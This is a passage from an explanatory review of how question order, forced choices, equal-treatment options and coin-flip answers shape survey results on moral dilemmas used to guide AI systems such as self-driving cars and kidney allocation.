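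Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order effect was no smaller among philosophers than among non-philosophers, although they had expected expertise to reduce it. Nor was it smaller, compared with other philosophers, among the 77% who already knew the trolley problem and its standard analysis, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment, or the 20% who considered themselves experts. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

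Careful thought did not reduce the order effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that moral philosophers are as susceptible as other people. AI designers therefore can't assume that recruiting ethicists or asking respondents to slow down will prevent order effects. Transplant doctors answering questions about kidneys might be more consistent, since they work under established rules, but this would need testing.

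In a longer series of cases, order can reverse the majority verdict. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people at the University of Göttingen five trolley cases in which one death would save three workers. Half the participants started with pushing a person into the train's path and moved by small steps to diverting the train with a switch. The other half saw the cases in reverse. They rated whether a railway employee should act from 1 to 6, with higher ratings favouring action. The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share of participants who opposed diverting the train rose from 32% to 68%. The push case averaged 2.16 in both orders.

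This shift is much larger than the one in an earlier experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, which used only the two standard cases. In that experiment, approval of the switch fell from 94% to 78% when the push came first. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps caused the larger shift, because respondents could never find a clear point at which killing one person to save three became acceptable. However, they did not vary the size of the steps, and 25 people in each order is a small sample. The result still suggests a risk for survey designers, who often write sets of cases that differ by one detail at a time.

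### Why the harsher case wins

Neither a desire for consistency nor anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer, easily explains this effect. Either could just as well lead people who first approve of the switch to approve of the push too, but few do.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who objects to the push may think, "You must not kill an innocent person," and then apply that rule to every later case. The push may instead provoke a strong emotion that determines the person's judgment of that case and influences their judgment of the next.

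Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, offer a third account, based on how each action causes its results. Diverting the train saves three people and, separately, kills one. If the train broke down on the sidetrack before hitting anyone, the three would still be safe. Respondents can therefore see the action as a rescue or as a killing, and they usually see a rescue. In the push case, the death is the means of stopping the train, so respondents can't think through how the push saves people without considering the killing. Respondents who see the push case first then notice the killing in the switch case too, but seeing the switch case first can't make the push look like only a rescue.

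They tested this account in a series of online experiments, again with ratings from 1 to 6. Among 172 people, approval of the switch fell from 4.40 when it came first to 3.51 when it came after the push, while ratings of the push hardly changed. They then wrote a case in which someone pushes three people off the track, saving them but letting the train run on and kill a fourth. Approval of the switch rose from 4.28 to 4.69 when it followed this case, although the evidence for the increase was borderline (p = 0.07). When they paired the two pushing cases, neither affected ratings of the other, whereas an anchoring account would predict a shift because their average ratings were about two points apart.

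Another explanation is that people are surer about the push, so their ratings of it change less. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of lives saved to 1,000, which brought ratings of the push close to the middle of the scale. Judging the push first still affected ratings of the switch, but not the other way round.

The pattern also appeared outside trolley cases. In an experiment with 532 people and stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous gas, approval of the more acceptable actions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when a harsher case came first. Whether the two cases came from the same story made no clear difference. Researchers often put filler questions between dilemmas so that respondents forget the last one. This experiment did not test fillers, but it suggests that changing the subject is not enough if the next dilemma has a similar structure.

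The causal account is incomplete. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* describes order effects in both directions as a remaining puzzle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found such effects in a second task, a choice between a safe and a risky rescue programme, where each answer moved towards the previous one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to kidney surveys, where either answer helps a patient and neither resembles pushing someone off a bridge. The patients are also drawn at random, so the questions don't move steadily from harsh to mild. But a survey that mixes ordinary pairs with a shocking one, such as a child against a convicted murderer, could produce the same kind of carry-over.

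### Long questionnaires

Awad and colleagues randomised the order of the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session, so they could estimate each feature's effect separately at each position. The estimates were very similar throughout. If many visitors had become careless towards the end, the effects would have shrunk, as they do when people always pick the option on the left. The similar estimates are therefore fairly good evidence against serious fatigue over 13 quick picture questions. They are weaker evidence about longer written surveys such as Boerstler and colleagues', which had 60 pairs in each session. Tired visitors were also free to leave the Moral Machine, which may have hidden some fatigue.

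Response speed is a poor measure of fatigue because people who have just read one scenario need less time to understand a similar one. Without instructions to reflect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants took a median of 49 seconds over their first trolley case and 34 over their second, and both cases involved a runaway boxcar.

The Moral Machine check is also weak evidence against carry-over between particular dilemmas, because it averages over everything that could have come before. If a dilemma about children made visitors more protective of the young in the next one, and a dilemma about doctors made them less so, the two effects could cancel out. To find them, researchers would have to sort the answers by the preceding dilemma. Awad and colleagues tried to reduce such effects by showing a short animation between dilemmas, to let visitors "mentally clear and shift".

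Some parts of a questionnaire come in a fixed order for good reasons. Keßler and Krumpal always presented five forced choices first, then five pairs with a lottery as a third answer, so that the lottery couldn't influence the forced choices. But a comparison of the two halves can't separate the effect of adding the lottery from the effect of having already judged five pairs.

The fixed order also complicates their finding that respondents' choices agreed with the general rules they thought fair. Respondents rated the rules only after choosing between patients, so they may have endorsed whichever rules fitted the choices they had just made. There is some evidence that people do this. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, philosophers judged several cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means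 to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% accepted it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this difference, as 59% accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push first. The effect of order on principles is therefore much less certain than its effect on verdicts about cases.

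### What random order leaves open

To deal with carry-over, researchers usually randomise the order of the dilemmas or *counterbalance* it, which means assigning equal numbers of people to each of several planned orders. Two dilemmas have only two possible orders, but 13 have more than six billion, so researchers only make each dilemma appear equally often in each position. That does not guarantee that each dilemma follows every other one equally often.

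Even perfect balancing averages the carry-over without removing it. In the study by Wiegmann and colleagues, about two thirds of one group favoured diverting the train and about two thirds of the other opposed it. Pooling the groups would have shown 50% opposed, making the public look evenly divided. The average also depends on what else is in the survey. Adding more cases like the push would lower approval of diverting the train, even if the researchers shuffled the cases thoroughly.

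One argument for using only each person's first answer is that no earlier dilemma can have influenced it. Wiegmann and colleagues treat judgements made in isolation as their baseline. This takes many participants, since they needed 100 people to get 20 ratings of each of their five cases. A first answer is also not necessarily well considered. Someone who has seen only the switch case may not have noticed that diverting the train kills an innocent person, which the push case makes hard to miss. Philosophers compare cases for this reason. The later answer may therefore be better informed, but it could equally be an overreaction to a case that differs in an important way.

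Researchers could learn more by showing people all the cases and then letting them revise their answers, which Wiegmann and colleagues' computer program did not allow. If the groups that saw the cases in different orders then agreed, their original difference probably came from cases each group had not yet seen. If they still disagreed, missing information could not be the reason. One reader of Schwitzgebel's article proposed also telling philosophers about the order effect before they reconsidered. Schwitzgebel replied that this might strengthen their wish to be consistent and so enlarge the effect, and that even stable answers might not be morally correct.

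Until someone runs such tests on the dilemmas that matter for a given AI system, designers should ask for separate results for each order. A pooled figure of 50% could mean that people disagree about a case, or that most of them change their verdict on it after seeing a harsher one.

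## Forcing a choice or allowing equal treatment

Some visitors to the Moral Machine presumably thought that a self-driving car should ignore whether a person is male or female, but the website gave them no way to express that view. When it showed them a man and a woman, they had to choose which one the car would kill, and the study counted their choice as a judgement about men and women.

An *equal-treatment option* is a third answer that lets respondents say the feature in question should not affect the decision. Adding one greatly changes the results, and researchers disagree about why.

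### The same questions with and without a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom eight questions about unavoidable crashes. Their samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each question dealt with a single feature, such as age, social status or the number of people on each side, and asked for a general rule instead of a verdict on one crash.

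About half the participants, chosen at random, had only two answers to choose from. On the question about age, they could have the car kill children to save elderly people or kill elderly people to save children. The other participants had a third answer, to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives further figures from the supplementary tables. When equal treatment was available, 77.3% chose it over saving children or adults, and the share who saved children fell from 96.1% to 22.2%. The share who saved the larger number of people fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

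Because people were assigned to the groups at random and the questions were otherwise identical, the extra answer must account for these differences. A forced choice counts even a slight leaning as a full vote. At most 2.1% of the three-answer group wanted the car to favour women. If the two groups held the same views, at least 85.6 of the 87.7 percentage points for women in the forced choice came from people who would have preferred equal treatment.

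Bigman and Gray's two-answer results match the Moral Machine's in direction but not in size, although they write that the two match closely. The Moral Machine's effect for gender was only 12 percentage points, meaning visitors saved the women about 56% of the time. A smaller effect is to be expected there, because the cases also differed in ways other than gender. The fall from 87.7% to almost nothing therefore exaggerates how much a third answer would have changed the Moral Machine's results.

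Bigman and Gray may also have raised the figures for equal treatment by the way they excluded inattentive participants. They dropped 647 of about 3,000 people for failing attention checks, one of which asked whether an equal-treatment answer had been available. In the three-answer group, this check removed people who had overlooked that answer. The exclusions can't explain the result for gender, though. If they were equally common in both groups, and every excluded person would have rejected equal treatment, about 77% would still have chosen it for gender. For age, the figure would fall to about 61%.

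Bigman and Gray also worried that people might like the third answer because it doesn't mention killing. In a second study, they gave 843 Americans a version of that answer in which the car decides whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". For gender, 92.6% chose this answer, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. For age, 61.1% chose it and 38.8% chose to save the young. For the number of lives, only 17.9% chose it, while 81.6% chose to save the larger group. (The supplementary table had swapped the figures for saving more people and saving fewer, an error that Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair.) A majority of 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

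In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other would also consider personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This was a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together. A respondent who wanted the car to protect children but strongly objected to its protecting the rich could reject the use of status only by rejecting the use of age too. The result is good evidence that people dislike a car that uses all these features, but much weaker evidence about age alone.

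Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that forced visitors to choose between Black and white people. The pooled answers might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same caution should apply to results on gender, age and status.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their reply to Bigman and Gray, agree that the method of measurement can affect the results and that their visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. They object mainly to the wording of the alternative, in which the first two answers describe a killing while the third has only pleasant associations. They suggest that an equally accurate but much less attractive wording of the third answer would be a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

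They find support for this in Bigman and Gray's own second study, which used more neutral wording. On half the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Differences between the samples may also explain part of the drop, because the first study used samples resembling the British and American populations, while the second used a convenience sample of Americans from Mechanical Turk. The drop was 16 points for age and 22 for the number of lives, but only 5 for gender. People's views seem firmer on whether a car should distinguish between men and women than on whether it should favour the young.

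Awad and colleagues also worry that people will choose whichever answer sounds most respectable, though they accept that every method has this problem to some degree. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people who endorse equality often discriminate in practice.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues also defend using cases that combine several features, since single-feature questions can't show how much one feature counts against another. They say visitors could also express a belief in equal treatment indirectly. Every case involved at least two features, so a visitor who thought the car should ignore age could decide by another feature. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no effect of age.

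Bigman and Gray's second study allows a rough check of this argument. Suppose everyone who favours equal treatment ignores the feature and so saves each side half the time. Even if everyone else always saves the favoured side, the feature's effect can be no larger than the share of people who reject equal treatment.

| Feature | Rejected equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study | Effect in the Moral Machine (percentage points) |
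|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.4% | 12 |
| Fitness | 11.2% | 16 |
| Status | 15.3% | 35 |
| Age | 38.9% | 49 |

All four effects are larger than this model allows, which suggests that some visitors let a feature influence them even though they would have told the car to ignore it. But the two groups were very different, so the smaller gaps may mean little. The gap for status is harder to dismiss, because that effect is more than twice as large as the model allows.

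### What the sliders add

Awad and colleagues then present previously unpublished data. After making 13 decisions, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their choices saw nine sliders, one for each feature the Moral Machine tested. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors moved it towards the lives they wanted to save. Leaving it in the middle meant equal treatment. The answers did not use the word "kill" or describe equality in attractive terms.

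Responses from the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider confirmed four strong preferences from the dilemmas: saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. The most common slider position was the middle for four weak preferences, which were for saving women, saving fitter people, saving pedestrians over passengers, and letting the car stay on course.

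Social status was the exception. In the dilemmas, visitors showed a sizeable preference for people of higher status, but on the slider the most common choice was to treat everyone equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias against people of low status, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

However, the website started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas just completed, rather than in the middle. A visitor who had saved the children would find the age slider set towards the baby. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may be reluctant to contradict what they have just done. Some may also have assumed that the website's estimate was correct, or adjusted the slider only a little.

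Awad and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating the analysis for each slider with only the visitors who had moved it, and they found the same pattern. For the least-used slider, this left 190,862 people, about a third of the total. But a slider's starting point can still influence visitors who move it. If a slider starts far to one side and a visitor moves it halfway to the middle, the visitor is still recorded as favouring that side.

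The starting positions would tend to make the slider answers resemble the earlier choices, so the continued preference for the young is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of visitors. The result for status is stronger evidence, because visitors moved towards equality even though the starting positions would have pulled them away from it. It also agrees with Bigman and Gray's surveys, which used different people and a different format.

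The sliders can also record weak preferences, which the three-answer questions cannot. Someone who thinks age should matter slightly can put the slider just off centre, but in Bigman and Gray's survey they must choose between "save children" and "treat equally". Many such people would probably choose equal treatment. The slider's midpoint is ambiguous too, since it had no label and a visitor might have left it there out of uncertainty.

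Awad and colleagues offer two explanations for why the methods disagree. People may have one stable set of preferences that each method captures differently, or their preferences may be fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled, so each method brings out a different part. If the second explanation is right, improving the questionnaire would not reveal the correct answer, because many respondents would not yet have a settled preference.

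### What equal treatment would mean on the road

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equal" doesn't tell a programmer what to do, because a car that treats a man and a woman equally still has to hit one of them. Bigman had earlier helped to introduce the equal-treatment answer that he and his co-authors criticise here as vague.

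They propose the term *impartiality* instead, following the philosopher Bernard Gert's use of the word. A choice is impartial with respect to some consideration if that consideration does not influence it. A car that is impartial with respect to gender ignores it, but a programmer must still add a rule for deciding what happens.

Someone who asks for equal treatment could mean any of several rules. Suppose that a car is heading towards a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If the car chooses at random, each has a 50% chance of dying. If it always stays on course, the woman dies. Both rules are impartial, because neither takes gender into account, but only choosing at random gives the two people equal chances.

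The rules also differ when the groups are unequal in size. With one person on one side and three on the other, a car that saves as many lives as possible kills the one person, while a car that chooses at random kills the three half the time. About 40% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment on the question about numbers, while only 0.3% wanted to save the smaller group. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that many people would reject equal treatment if a survey explained that it meant random choice, because the car would then often kill more people than necessary.

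Sometimes a programmer would need to combine rules. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A random choice among all three options would kill both a third of the time. Saving as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction. The car could apply that rule first and then choose left or right at random.

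Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman surveyed 102 people online in November 2023 to find out which rules people prefer. Each participant judged three dilemmas, which set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. They saw each dilemma three times, in random order, and the third answer was a different impartial rule each time, either inaction, random choice or alternation. Under alternation, for example, the car would run over a doctor in one crash and a homeless person in the next. The answers stated who would be killed.

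Overall, participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. The dilemma mattered more than the rule. Participants chose the impartial answer 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age, where they saved the child the other 59% of the time.

Some people who chose inaction may simply dislike swerving and not care about impartiality. But the same three rules appeared in every dilemma, so a liking for the rules can't explain why the figure was more than twice as high for gender as for age. The participants must also have had views about which features a car may consider.

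Alternation may have done worst because it isn't fully impartial. To alternate between doctors and homeless people, a car has to identify which group each person belongs to, then kill someone because their group is next. A car that alternated between swerving and staying on course would not need this information. Alternating between groups does split the deaths about equally, so its low score suggests that many people care more about how the car decides than about equal numbers of deaths.

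The result for age differs sharply from Bigman and Gray's, where 77% chose equal treatment in the first study and 61% in the second. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest that the earlier participants were responding directly to the idea of equality, whereas their own participants also had to accept a specific rule. Bigman and Gray's two studies fit this explanation, since support for ignoring age fell as the description of what the car would do became more explicit. But a sample of 102 gives a margin of error of up to ten points, so it is unclear whether a majority would save the child. Seeing nine similar questions in a row may also have led participants to compare the rules in a way they otherwise wouldn't have.

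### Leaving the choice to chance

Random choice is the most studied of these rules. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara measured moral outrage instead of asking only for a choice. According to Paulo and colleagues, they found that people were more outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group than by cars that killed at random. De Freitas and Cikara conclude that people prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues think instead that random choice appeals to people because it is impartial, and that other impartial rules might appeal to them at least as much. Their own survey supports this, since respondents preferred inaction to random choice.

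These findings need not conflict with research on machine discrimination. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report that people are less outraged when machines discriminate than when humans do. They suggest that people suspect humans, but not machines, of discriminating on purpose. De Freitas and Cikara's cars were deliberately instructed to kill a certain group, so this explanation would predict strong outrage at them. De Freitas and Cikara also compared two kinds of machine, rather than machines with humans.

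In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested whether people would still leave a choice to chance when doing so had a clear cost. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose whether one other student or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer decide, with a 50% chance of each outcome. On average, 1.5 students lose their earnings under the random draw, compared with one if the decision-maker chooses the smaller loss.

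Among 50 students who made this decision with real money, 48% took it from the single student and 46% chose the random draw. When another 52 students made the same decision hypothetically, the figures were 56% and 35%. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that real consequences make random choice more appealing, but with about 50 people in each group, the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The result does show that people choose a random draw even when the consequences are real.

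Bodenschatz and colleagues told the students beforehand that they would learn the result of the draw, so that nobody could choose it to avoid knowing who lost out. To find out whether choosing the draw looked like a moral decision or merely a way to avoid deciding, they asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the possible decisions according to how moral each was. On average, the random draw received 45 points and taking the money from one person received 44. Many people evidently regard random choice as a moral decision, but this doesn't prove that the original students chose it for moral reasons, since the ratings came from different people.

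Bodenschatz and colleagues also surveyed Americans about life-and-death cases. When a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 68% of 389 people chose to kill one and 31% preferred a random draw. Another 372 people considered a hospital algorithm that could send its only available specialist to either a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of this group, 51% wanted the algorithm to choose at random.

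Respondents probably chose random selection for different reasons in the two questions. A respondent who lets chance decide between one death and two accepts a higher expected number of deaths for the sake of fairness. In the hospital question, the younger patient has more to gain and the older one is more likely to survive, so a respondent might consider them about equally deserving and let chance decide. A designer could apply the fairness principle behind the first answer to other cases, but the second answer may only mean that the hospital case is close.

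People may also consider random choice fair without wanting it. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports an online survey of 330 people, who rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, yet slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules. Asking which decision is fairest could therefore lead to a different system than asking which decision people want. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers random choice as a compromise for a related conflict, in which people approve of cars that minimise deaths but won't buy one that is certain to sacrifice them.

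### Which preferences survive a change of format

The preference for saving more lives was the most consistent across question formats. Saving more lives was the most common choice in the dilemmas, on the sliders, and in every survey that offered equal treatment or random choice, but its lead varied greatly. Almost everyone saved the larger group in a forced choice, and 60% did so when the alternative was to "treat equally". In the experiment with real money, saving the larger group led random choice by only two points. The preference for humans over pets also appeared on the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it.

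The preferences for women, fitter people and people of higher status disappear once respondents can choose equal treatment. Status is the most troubling case for forced-choice surveys. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, high status and crossing legally had the same effect, 35 percentage points each. On the sliders, which allowed equal treatment, visitors still favored pedestrians who crossed legally but no longer favored those of high status. A designer who had seen only the dilemmas could not have predicted which preference would remain.

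The preference for law-abiding people is less certain than the sliders suggest. Equal treatment was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study, while a small majority favoured law-abiding people in the second. The majority was small enough that the result could easily change again with different wording.

Hardly anyone in these surveys wanted a car to favour the old over the young. The share who wanted it to favour the young was 22%, 39% or 59%, depending on how the researchers described the alternative. The surveys therefore don't show whether most people want a car to consider age at all, but they do suggest that if it does, the public would expect it to protect children.

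Staying on course had almost no influence on people's choices in the Moral Machine, but it was the most popular rule when Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman offered it as an alternative to choosing by personal features. The results are compatible because people may give inaction little weight against other considerations but still favor it when they want the car to ignore who the victims are.

Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by asking whether a feature should count and then, if not, how the car should decide. The second question matters because a pedestrian already in the car's path will certainly die if the car does nothing, but has an even chance of survival if it chooses at random.

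## Letting respondents abstain, flip a coin or compromise

An *indecision option*, such as "flip a coin", lets respondents decline to pick either profile. It spares undecided people from inventing a preference, but researchers then have to work out what the answer means. A respondent who would rather toss a coin than choose between two kidney patients may believe, like people who pick an equal-treatment option, that the difference between the patients shouldn't count, or may think it does count but be unable to decide.

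### Why people decline to choose

The two patients may seem equal. Philosophers call this a symmetrical dilemma. McElfresh and colleagues illustrate it with *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. Any reason for sparing one child applies equally to the other. Many philosophers accept a coin toss in such cases.

People also hesitate between options that clearly differ. Both may seem bad, as when a shopper finds no product good enough and buys nothing, or both may seem so good that rejecting either is painful. Each may also be better in a different way, as when one patient is younger and the other drinks less. A respondent who flips a coin in this last case doesn't necessarily consider the patients equal. If they were equal, a small improvement in one, such as one drink fewer, should decide the choice, but someone torn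 between age and drinking may remain just as torn.

Some people don't want to be the one who decides. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology showing that people often "do not want to play god" and would prefer someone or something else to take responsibility. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of following a computer's choice because it would spare them regret and guilt.

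The same interviews show that undecided people may use one feature to break a tie when they have to choose. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went with the patient who would gain more years of life. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longest. A survey would record both answers as ordinary preferences, with no sign that they were tie-breakers.

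The wording of the third answer also limits which reasons people can express. A coin toss is a way of allocating the kidney, so a respondent who wants doctors to decide may reject it. Economists' surveys often let people choose none of the options or keep what they already have, which *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) calls "opt-out" and "status quo" formats. But in the kidney question, choosing neither patient would waste the kidney. Dickerson and colleagues, who found that language models rarely choose the coin, tried replacing it with answers that give a reason: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". They tried these only on models, but a survey could offer them to people.

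### Counting the coin flips

In the first of their two studies, McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups of Americans the same 15 kidney questions. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to choose a patient. On every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues call that patient the majority patient and the other the minority patient.

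The group with the coin cast 581 votes for majority patients and 74 for minority patients, and flipped the coin 275 times, or in 30% of answers. The other group cast 751 and 149 votes. The majority patients' share of the vote depends on what a designer does with the coin flips:

- If the designer drops them, it is 581 ÷ 655 = 88.7%.
- If the designer gives half of each flip to each patient, it is 718.5 ÷ 930 = 77.3%.
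- If the survey forces a choice, it is 751 ÷ 900 = 83.4%.

Dropping the flips assumes that undecided people would divide like everyone else, while splitting them assumes that undecided people have no leaning. McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions against the forced choices and rejected them (p < 0.01). If the two groups held the same views, and the coin attracted only people who would otherwise have had to pick a patient, about 195 of the 275 flips (71%) would have gone to the majority patient in a forced choice. The undecided leaned towards that patient, but less strongly than the rest.

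Individual questions vary widely around this average. On the tenth question, the vote was 22 to 5 with 35 coin flips, but 54 to 6 when people had to choose. By the same reasoning, nearly everyone who flipped the coin would have chosen the majority patient if forced. They seem to have shared a slight preference that they thought too weak to decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe such a case, in which the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped the coin when they were allowed to. The researchers suggest that forced choices are therefore biased against people who drink a little more than average.

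On the fifth question, nobody in the group that could choose a coin flip chose the minority patient, but nine of the 60 people in the other group did. Some of those nine were probably guessing.

The p-values overstate the statistical evidence. McElfresh and colleagues pooled the votes and used Pearson's chi-squared test, which treats every vote as independent. But each person answered 15 questions, and someone who cares a lot about dependants will tend to vote that way throughout. The researchers mention no adjustment for this. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.1 between one person's votes would be enough to make the result for dropping the flips non-significant at the 5% level. The result for splitting them would stay significant up to a somewhat higher correlation.

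McElfresh and colleagues warn that an indecision option could also change the winner. In their invented example, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 in a forced choice but loses by 4 to 5 when seven people abstain. This didn't happen in their study, where the same patient led on each of the 15 questions under every method of counting. A forced choice would therefore have been enough to show which patient was more popular, but a designer who wants to know how much drinking should count against age needs the size of the lead, which depends on the method. On the tenth question, the coin flip got more votes than the two patients combined, so a designer who treats it as a real answer would have to let chance decide.

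### Modelling hesitation

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to infer from people's answers why they hesitate. Their models give each patient a *utility*, written u(A) or u(B), which is a weighted sum of features, like the score in the linear model described earlier. The models also give each respondent a threshold, λ, and one of five rules for when to flip the coin.

| Type of rule | Rule | The respondent flips a coin when |
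|---|---|---|
| Difference-based | Small difference | u(A) and u(B) differ by less than λ |
| Difference-based | Large difference | u(A) and u(B) differ by more than λ |
| Desirability-based | Both poor | u(A) and u(B) are both below λ |
| Desirability-based | Both good | u(A) and u(B) are both above λ |
| Conflict-based | No clear winner | neither patient is better on every feature by at least λ |

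Suppose one pair of patients has utilities of 9 and 7 and another has 3 and 1. A respondent who follows the small-difference rule with a threshold of 3 flips the coin for both pairs. A respondent who follows the both-good rule with a threshold of 6 flips it only for the first. Researchers can tell the rules apart by showing each person many different pairs.

The small-difference rule slightly relaxes the usual assumption that people are undecided only between options they value equally. If three patients have utilities of 10, 8.5 and 7 and the threshold is 2, the respondent flips a coin between the first and second and between the second and third, but chooses the first over the third.

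Real people don't follow such rules perfectly, so the models add random variation. Under the small-difference rule, the score for choosing A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for the coin is λ. The probability of each answer is

e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all three answers

If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and λ is 1, the respondent chooses A 47% of the time, flips the coin 47% of the time and chooses B 6% of the time.

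McElfresh and colleagues model a forced choice by assuming that people hesitate just as often when they have no way to express it. The respondent first draws an answer with the probabilities above. If the answer is to flip a coin, they draw again until they get a patient with probability q, and otherwise pick a patient at random. In the example, A's share would be 88% if the respondent always drew again, which is equivalent to dropping the coin flips, and 70% if they always picked at random, which is equivalent to splitting the coin flips between the patients. The vote totals in the first study fit a q slightly above one half. The model does not account for people like those in the interviews, who broke ties using a single feature.

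In the second study, 132 people who could flip a coin and 132 who could not each judged 40 random pairs. The researchers fitted each rule to 20 of a person's answers and used it to predict the other 20. They left out 26 people who never flipped the coin. For comparison, they tried a standard logit model, a small neural network and a model that answers at random.

| Model | People it predicted best, with the coin (of 106) | People it predicted best, forced choice (of 132) |
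|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| No clear winner | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No rule suits everyone, but among people who could choose to flip a coin, the small-difference rule did best of the five and the both-good rule did nearly as well. These respondents apparently hesitated most when both patients seemed to deserve the kidney. The neural network did best for more people than any rule, but it often memorised the 20 answers it was trained on. For the median person with the coin option, it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing.

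The small-difference and both-good rules predicted answers slightly better than the standard model. For the median person, they gave the chosen answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing among three answers.

In the forced group, the two difference-based rules beat the standard model by 63% to 58%, but this may be an artifact of how the models were set up. The difference-based rules count the gap between the patients twice, once in each patient's score. Because the researchers limited every feature's weight to between −1 and 1, this double counting meant those rules could make more confident predictions than the standard model. The desirability-based rules, which count the gap once, did no better than the standard model. The small-difference and large-difference rules also had identical median scores in this group, although they are based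 on opposite assumptions about when people hesitate. Forced choices evidently contain little information about who would rather have abstained, or why.

McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes use random methods largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid responsibility. Their models don't test the second idea, because all five rules make hesitation depend on the patients, and someone who wants to avoid responsibility may be equally reluctant whoever the patients are.

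The estimated feature weights were similar under all the rules and in both groups. People favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependants. The choice of rule therefore matters more for predicting when people will abstain than for learning which features they care about.

### Offering a compromise

Many policies can partly satisfy each of two values, although some goods, such as a kidney, can't be divided. *Robots in the moral loop* criticises the usual yes-or-no dilemmas for leaving trade-offs between values "unobserved".

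*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against Country B, but it can shorten the war by bombing civilians. If it drops no bombs, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, about six soldiers are saved for every four civilians killed. Respondents said which outcome felt morally right.

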